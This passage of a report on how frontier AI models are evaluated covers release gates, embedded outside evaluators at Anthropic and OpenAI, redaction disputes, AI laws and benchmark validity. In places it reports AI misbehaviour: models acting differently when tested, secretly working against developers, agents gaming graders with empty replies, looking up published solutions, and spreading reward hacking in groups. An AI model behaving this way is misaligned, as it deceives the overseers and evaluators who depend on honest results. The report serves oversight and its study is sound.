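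The training delay was therefore a matter of judgement. The hold on releases is more like a gate, because it ends when a particular safeguard is good enough. Tests of the filters presumably informed the decision, but someone at Anthropic must decide what catch rate is enough, and outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept its word unless it publishes that rate.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research into making later models more capable. A fixed wait is easy to verify, but it ends on day 14 regardless of what anyone has found. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued after OpenAI's August pause that a company should wait until it meets a safety standard, rather than for a set time. The 14 days could help Anthropic meet such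 a standard if it has tests to run during them and somebody can extend the wait after a bad result.

### The pressure to release

Everyone who runs a release gate works for a company that earns money by releasing products, and deadlines are the clearest way this puts pressure on them. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety evals to a few days. A short test can still be good if it is automated and ready to run, but testers who have only days can't do much about a surprising result.

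Companies can also change the threshold. METR found that developers' policies commonly provide for updates over time, and they should, because early thresholds were partly guesswork. But when a company revises a threshold just after a model has crossed it, the new threshold doesn't show whether the company learned something or just wanted to release the model. A simple safeguard is to apply the new threshold only from the next model onwards. If the company wants to release the current model under the looser threshold, it can record an exception and name the person who approved it.

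At OpenAI, the leaders who can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice are also responsible for the company's revenue. The board committee is a check on them, provided that it hears about every rejection. The Next Web also mentions a series of departures from OpenAI's safety teams. People leave for many reasons, but a release review is weaker when the staff most likely to object have gone.

Amodei acknowledged in September that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. According to the November essay, a "Race to the Top" can counteract this. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and Amodei says the companies then become much more interested in the practice. The essay also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that six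 weeks is "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, is less convinced. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says he thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. That seems a fair reading of a voluntary system. The six-week delay is evidence of restraint, but no rule required it. It also came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, so the company will have to explain the next delay to more shareholders.

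OpenAI points to its own pauses as evidence that it is pacing development. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety group Fathom, told Axios that the August effort looked genuine, but that whether it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to see the same difficulty. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, which may be hard to agree on. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to change the incentives and strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before release.

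## Who evaluates from outside, and what does the law require?

Outside evaluators have no launch date to meet, so they don't face one of the pressures on a company's own testers. But they usually see only what the developer agrees to show them, and they need the developer's permission to test again. Few laws set the terms of that access, so developers and evaluators mostly negotiate them.

### Who the evaluators are

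Several organisations that test frontier models are nonprofits. METR studies what models can do on their own and assesses risks inside the companies that build them. Transluce studies behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and makes tools for examining agents' transcripts. SecureBio works on biological risks. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model is secretly working against its developer, and offers a monitoring product called Watcher.

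Governments have their own testers. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Both can draw on classified knowledge of weapons that a nonprofit doesn't have, but they also answer to politicians who may want AI companies to invest in their country.

Consulting firms are the newest outside evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a plan for Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to attack models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture knows how large businesses use AI, and few nonprofits do. But it also earns money by helping those businesses adopt AI, so bad news about Claude could hurt that work.

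### What an evaluator can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) separates three things an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. It describes three levels of access. At the lowest, the evaluator can send the model inputs and read its outputs, but has little other information about it. The middle level adds a partial view of the model's workings and substantial information about it. At the highest level, the evaluator can examine the whole model and has comprehensive information about it.

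In practice, evaluators have worked from roughly four positions:

| Access | What the evaluator can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the released version treats ordinary users and attackers | Everything that happened before release |
| Unreleased model | What the model can do, sometimes with its filters off and its reasoning visible | How the company uses the model and responds to alarms |
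| Internal documents | Whether the evidence supports the company's safety claims | Whatever the documents leave out |
| A desk inside the company | How training, monitoring and decisions work in practice | Whatever lies outside the agreed scope |

An outside tester hired by the online shop could find out whether a stranger can get a refund using only the public chat window. But the tester would have to read the shop's release records or talk to its staff to find out that it had known about the fault for a month.

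Evaluators need time as much as they need access. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, whereas OpenAI reportedly allowed only a few days for some of its own safety evaluations.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an example of work on unreleased models. It assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use themselves. Each company gave METR its most capable internal models, along with the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer. METR wrote that, apart from a few cases noted in the report, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

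A review of documents can also produce criticism. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the section on models that automate research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the section. It published an updated review next to the original, with an appendix on the differences, so anyone can check what the criticism changed.

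Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it. The danger also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which an evaluator can't test by questioning the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it offers embedded evaluation, but the break-in makes the point about internal use hard to dispute.

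Developers have a fair reason to be careful about giving outsiders access, since each one is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", and pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started on those terms. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their findings. They worked in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment and with its internal tools. According to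 EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

That right had been in dispute. Two days before the announcement, Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarized a Reuters report that both companies had tried to control what evaluators could publish. Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cutting material as a way to protect confidential information. Anthropic therefore doesn't offer all evaluators the freedom from a veto that METR has.

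The first large result, METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, came out on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about eleven weeks. METR conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

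METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version. Anthropic said it did so because the material could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

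Anthropic probably didn't redact the evidence to make itself look better, since METR could still publish a conclusion that many people found alarming. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert who read it might arrive at 1.3 or at 3, but nobody outside the two organisations can read it.

A committee of the British parliament asked to see the unredacted report. On December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that keeping information from competitors was no reason to withhold a confidential copy from a committee, and asked for one by December 11.

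Byrne's argument seems right in principle. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a reason not to publish the evidence, but showing it confidentially to someone who doesn't leak it wouldn't speed anyone up. If Anthropic doesn't trust a committee of politicians to keep the evidence secret, it could show it to the AI Security Institute, which it already works with, and let the institute report whether METR's conclusions follow from it.

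### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman had also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16. It named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
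| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures its monitors may have missed | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment evals capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but publishes some findings |

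These questions are useful, and METR's is perhaps the best, because METR can sample the records of a real training run and look for what OpenAI's own tests missed. OpenAI and METR also have a preliminary agreement on a further test of OpenAI's monitors.

The access is much narrower than an employee's, though, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls it "not comparable." Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, can use a handful of models and read selected evals, a large number of transcripts and the safety case documents. They can request more, and will report what OpenAI granted and declined.

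OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee. If the internal model deceives people more than the released ones do, the public won't learn this from the report, although the committee will know.

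Apollo's difficulty is with what people tell it. It may talk freely with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, but if anyone else approaches it, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A rule against publishing hearsay is reasonable, since engineers are sometimes wrong, but the rule about unapproved staff is harder to defend, because people with something awkward to report are the least likely to want OpenAI involved.

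Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such conditions publicly, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential part of the agreement. Explaining the conditions doesn't recover the missing evidence, but it lets readers know that some is missing.

Critics quickly compared the terms with Altman's promise. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An evaluator might learn from staff messages about a problem that nobody thought to mention. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI employee Lama Ahmad wrote that assessors were getting deep access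 to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) rightly welcomed OpenAI's voluntary choice of credible partners, but also noted that the result didn't meet Altman's commitment. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, which will show whether OpenAI is willing to broaden the pilot's narrow terms.

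### The evaluators' own conditions

In December 2025, before these agreements, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, published a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluation to count as independent. For example, the developer must have no financial or organisational control over the evaluator. The standard comes with a checklist. Transluce will use the standard to document its terms at OpenAI.

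The forum went further in September 2026 with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than a hundred people signed it at first, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and senior staff at Transluce. Some of the signatories would benefit from a larger market for evaluators, but the conditions are specific enough to judge on their merits:

| The letter asks for | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
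|---|---|---|
| Access equal to that of highly privileged staff | Employee-like access | Selected models, tests and records |
| Redaction only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information |
| No payment that depends on the findings | No payment; free use of Anthropic's models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
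| Candid one-to-one talks with relevant staff | About 15 interviews | Apollo can talk freely only to approved staff |

Anthropic comes closer to the letter's terms on access, but both companies fall well short on redaction. Even under the letter's wording, METR's evidence might still have been redacted, because Anthropic could argue that its research methods are the kind of intellectual property the letter allows it to protect. A stricter rule would name someone other than the developer to settle such disputes.

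Under the letter's proposals, evaluators would also have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding, and a direct line to the company's board. Transluce has such a line. OpenAI published seven principles for assessors four days after the letter. They include time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is normal for security flaws, where early publication helps attackers. It makes less sense for a finding that a company's evals are poor, because attackers can't quickly exploit that.

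Even perfect access would not be enough. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make evaluators' findings useful, and Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has stressed expertise and repeatable tests. An evaluator with the same access as staff could read internal messages for a month and come away with only an impression. The share of planted attacks that reach human review, which GovAI wants companies to publish, would be firmer evidence because next year's evaluator could repeat the test.

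### How independent are they?

Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), an article by CalMatters, quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's State Assembly. Evaluators had told her that they had to be careful because "we want them to let us back in", and she wondered what they were leaving unsaid. The remark is secondhand and the evaluators are unnamed, but evaluators do have an incentive to avoid upsetting companies that control their access. Anthropic let METR in for a much closer look three months after METR's critical review in May, which is some evidence that evaluators can be critical and still be let back in. But METR is the best-known evaluator in the field, so a company that shut it out would have to explain why, and a smaller organisation doesn't have that protection.

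Evaluators' financial ties are a separate problem. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces connections between AI companies, charities and the forum's members. Billionaires who invest in the companies also fund charities that fund the evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. One METR board member, for example, was also a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about similar ties between BP, Shell and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures".

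METR's policy on conflicts of interest has a good test, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less if METR published every detail of the conflict. Bak-Coleman thinks the answer may be yes for the whole field. The funding links are indirect, and Bak-Coleman doesn't show that a donor changed a finding. But outside evaluation is partly meant to convince people who don't trust the developer, and they are entitled to care who funds it.

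Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, goes through AEF-1 clause by clause. These are the clearest gaps:

- The checklist asks whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a competitor at the same time. It doesn't ask about recent jobs, past consulting or job offers. One evaluator on METR's Anthropic assessment was talking to Anthropic about a job, and the answer on the form was still "No". The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks about the previous 48 months.
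- The rule against financial control covers the company under evaluation but not its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now an assessor at OpenAI. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar the work.
- Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- A developer can influence this year's findings by controlling next year's access.

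METR disclosed one evaluator's job talks in its own report, so readers can take them into account. But disclosure is a weak remedy when the evidence is secret, because readers can't check METR's reasoning and have to trust its evaluators. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but AEF-1 lacks rules of this kind.

Goodfire's independence is doubtful for other reasons too. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's research may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the company is better described as a supplier than as an independent assessor.

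In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The last objection is the hardest to answer, since a bank, by comparison, can't dismiss its supervisors.

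The evaluators accept part of this. In their letter, they ask for secure funding so that an unflattering finding can't ruin them, and they describe embedded evaluation as a complement to wider public oversight. Transluce says the same of its own pilot. METR takes no payment from Anthropic and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can withstand losing a developer's goodwill, but it can't buy access. Anthropic agrees that there is no settled system for funding this work and says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. A levy on all frontier developers, with a public body choosing the evaluators, would address both funding and access, but it would require a law.

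### What the law requires of developers

Nearly everything described so far is voluntary. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but they decide the terms. AI laws mostly require developers to test, monitor and report, and have only recently begun to require them to allow audits.

| Law | Test | Monitor | Report | Audit |
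|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Before sale, against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Mostly self-assessment |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks | Assess and reduce serious risks; keep track of incidents | Serious incidents, without undue delay | None on a schedule, but the European Commission can evaluate a model |
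| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks | As the framework promises, including for internal use | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework | As the framework promises | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | None |

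High-risk systems under the EU Act include software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. The category of general-purpose models with systemic risk covers the largest models, and the law presumes a model belongs in it if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In California and New York, the main duties fall on frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

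The EU's rule on high-risk systems resembles the shop's release record in that the company must set its thresholds before it sees the results. The American laws require a company to publish its own method and follow it, but they don't prescribe a test. A company can therefore be punished for breaking a commitment, but it runs little risk if the commitment is vague. SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks.

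Maximum fines are much higher in the EU than under California's SB 53. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. In the EU, the maximum for a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

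The incident rules cover only disasters and near-disasters, so a developer doesn't have to report that its chatbot gave customers wrong answers about refunds. Reports under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which publishes only anonymous summaries. That may encourage companies to be frank, but outside researchers still depend on the news as much as before.

The law is changing fastest on auditing. In the EU, most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance, though some biometric systems need an outside body, and products such as medical devices keep the outside checks they already had. For the largest models, the code of practice calls for independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. The code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way to demonstrate compliance. California's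 SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but not to use them.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, resembles the California and New York laws, but from 2028 it also requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Illinois was the first state to require this. The value of these audits will depend on what the auditor has to check, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its framework without assessing whether the framework was any good.

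California has begun regulating AI auditors before deciding which developers must give them access. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, which establishes standards for "independent verification organizations" that would employ evaluators. AB 1405, signed the same month, creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise, by November, whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most advanced developers and how it should define an adequate audit. Regulating auditors first makes some sense, because a duty to hire an auditor does little good if anyone can claim to be one. But evaluators who worry that developers won't let them back in need a legal right of access, which a registry doesn't give them.

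### When a company builds on someone else's model

The online shop rents its model, so hardly any of these duties apply to it. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 are aimed at companies that have trained a frontier model, which the shop hasn't done. In the EU, the duties on general-purpose models stay with the supplier, who must also give companies like the shop enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that retrains a model normally takes over the supplier's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, and no ordinary shop will retrain a model on that scale.

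A company's legal duties depend more on what the AI product is for than on who made the model. In the EU, a refund agent isn't a high-risk system, so the shop using it mainly has to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. If the shop adapts the same agent to rank applicants for warehouse jobs, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with the full duties to test, monitor and report. If it buys a finished hiring tool instead, it has the lighter duties of a deployer. It must follow the supplier's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool, monitor its performance, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the supplier about serious incidents.

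The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, saying the technical standards weren't ready. For uses such as hiring, the duties would then apply from December 2027 at the latest. A company with a hiring tool still has good reason to collect its test results before then, because it can't recreate a year of monitoring data afterwards.

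Ordinary law still applies to a refund agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay. No AI statute was involved, and it made no difference who had built the bot. For most companies, this kind of liability is a better reason to run evals than anything in the table above.

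### Voluntary standards

Companies without a legal duty to test often follow a standard, usually because a customer or an insurer asks for one. Under NIST's free AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a company assigns responsibility for AI risks, describes how people will use the system and whom it could hurt, measures the risks, and acts on the results. For the refund agent, those steps would produce a named owner, a list of failures such as paying a stranger, the eval suite, and a release gate. NIST doesn't set a pass mark. In Texas, a company that substantially follows the framework's profile for generative AI can use that as a defence under the state's AI law.

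ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard, covers similar topics, and outsiders can certify that a company meets it. The company needs a policy, risk assessments, records of what it measured, internal audits and regular management reviews. An accredited firm inspects these and issues a certificate, normally for three years with a yearly check. Accounting and certification firms already know this work well from older information security standards.

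The inspector checks that the shop decides what to measure, measures it and responds to the results, but doesn't rerun the kettle test. A shop with a pass mark of 80% could still have complete paperwork, so a business choosing a support agent should ask its supplier for the test results as well as the certificate.

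## Do test results carry over to real use?

A supplier can test its product honestly, calculate the score correctly and still mislead the buyer. Hospitals learned this from a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a medical-records software company, supplied it to hundreds of US hospitals. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,000 stays at their hospital.

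Wong's team and Epic both measured how often the program gives a higher risk score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, and Wong's team found 0.63. At the alert threshold Wong's team studied, the program missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. The gap between the two sides' results probably came partly from differences in the patients and in how each side defined and timed sepsis. Epic has since revised the program and advised hospitals to train it on their own records before using it.

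AI agents have the same problem and some new ones. An agent does so many kinds of work that a test can cover only a small part of it, and its training data may include the test. Unlike the sepsis program, an agent can also look for a shortcut to a good score or recognise that somebody is testing it.

### Faulty tests

Sometimes the test itself is wrong. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research from its code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42%. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness, so nobody could reproduce their exact results. After fixes to the test and a switch to a less restrictive agent harness, the same model scored 95%.

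Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 53 points came from the new harness. This matters because a grader that rejects correct answers is broken, but a restrictive harness may be what customers actually use, in which case the lower score is closer to the performance they get.

Faulty tests can also rank models in the wrong order. One METR benchmark estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In some tasks, the agent was told to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. Claude models stopped at the stated score, as instructed, and failed, while models that ignored it did better. The shop would make the same mistake if its policy allowed refunds of up to $100 but its grader passed only refunds below $100.

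People are more likely to look for faults in a test after a disappointing score, so faults that raise scores tend to last longer. One such fault let an agent pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks by sending empty replies. The shop should therefore check a sample of passes as carefully as it checks failures.

### Tests that measure something else

A test can work as its designers intended and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly.

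Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, summarize their longer paper, *Measurement to Meaning*. They treat construct validity as one of five kinds of validity, and argue that validity depends on what someone claims from a score as well as on the test. The table applies their five questions to the refund agent:

| Validity | Question | How the shop's test could fall short |
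|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | It has no orders paid for by gift card |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with a trusted measure? | Agents with high scores do badly when experienced staff review their work |
| Construct | Does the test measure the intended quality? | The judge rewards a warm tone when it should assess accuracy |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Every test customer writes clear, complete English |
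| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | A good average leads to a release that serves Spanish speakers badly |

Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. In their view, a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. A claim about specialised science in general would need evidence from more subjects and from open-ended questions. GPQA offers little support for a claim of general reasoning ability, because it doesn't test reasoning outside science or compare its results with those of other reasoning tests.

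The shop could overstate its own results in the same way. Suppose the agent passes 98% of the shop's 200 refund tasks. If those tasks resemble real complaints, the shop can reasonably conclude that the agent handles refunds properly. To claim that the agent gives good customer service, the shop would also need evidence about deliveries, cancellations and everything else customers write about.

Many published benchmarks have weaknesses of this kind. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

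Test makers often choose questions because they are easy to get. About 12% of the benchmarks took all their questions from readily available sources, and more did so in part. This can limit what the results show. For example, a mathematics exam designed for people without calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good result on it is weak evidence that a system can handle awkward numbers.

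The review shows only what researchers reported, and a benchmark can be sound even if its paper doesn't justify it. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and most of the papers it covered had only one main reviewer. So it is good evidence of careless practice, but it can't show how inaccurate the resulting scores are.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. If two tests measure the same quality, they should rank the models in roughly the same order. But when both tests were of bias, of refusal of harmful requests or of detection of unsafe content, the rankings often had little or nothing in common. For some pairs, models that ranked higher on one test tended to rank lower on the other. Rankings from a reasoning test and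 a knowledge test agreed about as well as rankings from two reasoning tests, so the two labels may not describe separate abilities.

A test's scoring method often affected model rankings more than the subject it was meant to measure did. Tests that used an LLM judge tended to rank models similarly, even when one tested refusal and another tested reasoning. A company that uses the same judge to score accuracy, empathy and clarity could get three scores that reflect the judge's general preferences instead of those qualities.

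BBQ, a widely used test of bias, may also measure reasoning ability. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may one that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A model could therefore improve its BBQ score by reasoning better, without becoming less biased. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model, so buyers learn very little about its bias.

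Weak agreement doesn't prove that a test is bad, because bias and safety have several parts and two sound tests may measure different ones. The study also grouped benchmarks under fairly broad labels. But its results were similar for models from before and after October 2024, so they don't seem specific to one generation. A buyer who sees "safety: 94%" should ask to read ten of the test questions, which are usually more informative than the label.

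### Tests whose answers have leaked

Language models train on huge amounts of text from the internet, and some of that text contains test questions and their answers. A model that has memorised an answer can get the question right without having the ability the test is meant to measure. This is called contamination, and it can happen even if the developer tries to prevent it.

One way to check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems from 2021. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. The strongest models did almost as well as before, so contamination had inflated some scores but didn't explain most of the progress.

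An agent can also find the answer during the test, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls solution contamination. In 2025, CAISI searched its old transcripts for examples. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had passed by looking up a published solution, and one involving OpenAI's earlier model o3. In another incident, CAISI had accidentally left an answer in a configuration file that agents could read.

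The two kinds of contamination need different precautions. Cutting off internet access stops an agent from looking up a solution, but not from using answers it memorised in training. Removing access can also make the test less realistic. CAISI had allowed internet access during software-repair tasks because the agents needed to install other programs, as a working programmer would.

To limit contamination, Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret and checking whether the others were in models' training data. A program can also generate new questions for each test. But a benchmark can lose its value even if no question leaks, because developers keep the training methods that raise scores on it and drop the others. After enough rounds, their methods suit the benchmark better than they suit the work it represents.

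The shop's own developers can contaminate its tests, even though the tests aren't on the internet. If someone pastes the kettle complaint into the agent's prompt as an example of a correct refund, the agent will probably pass the kettle test from then on, whether or not it can handle a toaster with a bent lever. The shop should also write a test for the toaster case and keep that case out of the prompt.

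### Tests that don't match the product

Anthropic advises testing an agent that works in roughly the same way as the one in production, including its model, prompt, tools and limits. If the live agent must wait eight seconds for the order database but the test version gets an instant answer, the test won't show what the agent tells customers while they wait.

Customers are harder to simulate than software. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a report on an October 2025 workshop of more than 40 experts, describes current simulations of real-world settings as poor proxies because statistical models don't capture human behaviour well. DoorDash's chatbot did hand over conversations about as often with simulated customers as with real ones, but that was one measure for one type of request. Simulated customers may also explain the problem in full and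 answer every question, when a real customer might send a blurry photograph and stop replying.

Tests can also be shorter than real use. Tabassi and colleagues note that most benchmarks last minutes or hours, while some agents work for longer, gathering information and making mistakes that affect later steps. After months of conversation, an agent that remembers its users may treat two customers with the same complaint differently, and a test that always starts with a blank memory can't detect this.

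An agent tested alone may also behave differently in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check by cheating. The experiments used more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if they saw that the system had accepted the teammate's work. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest.

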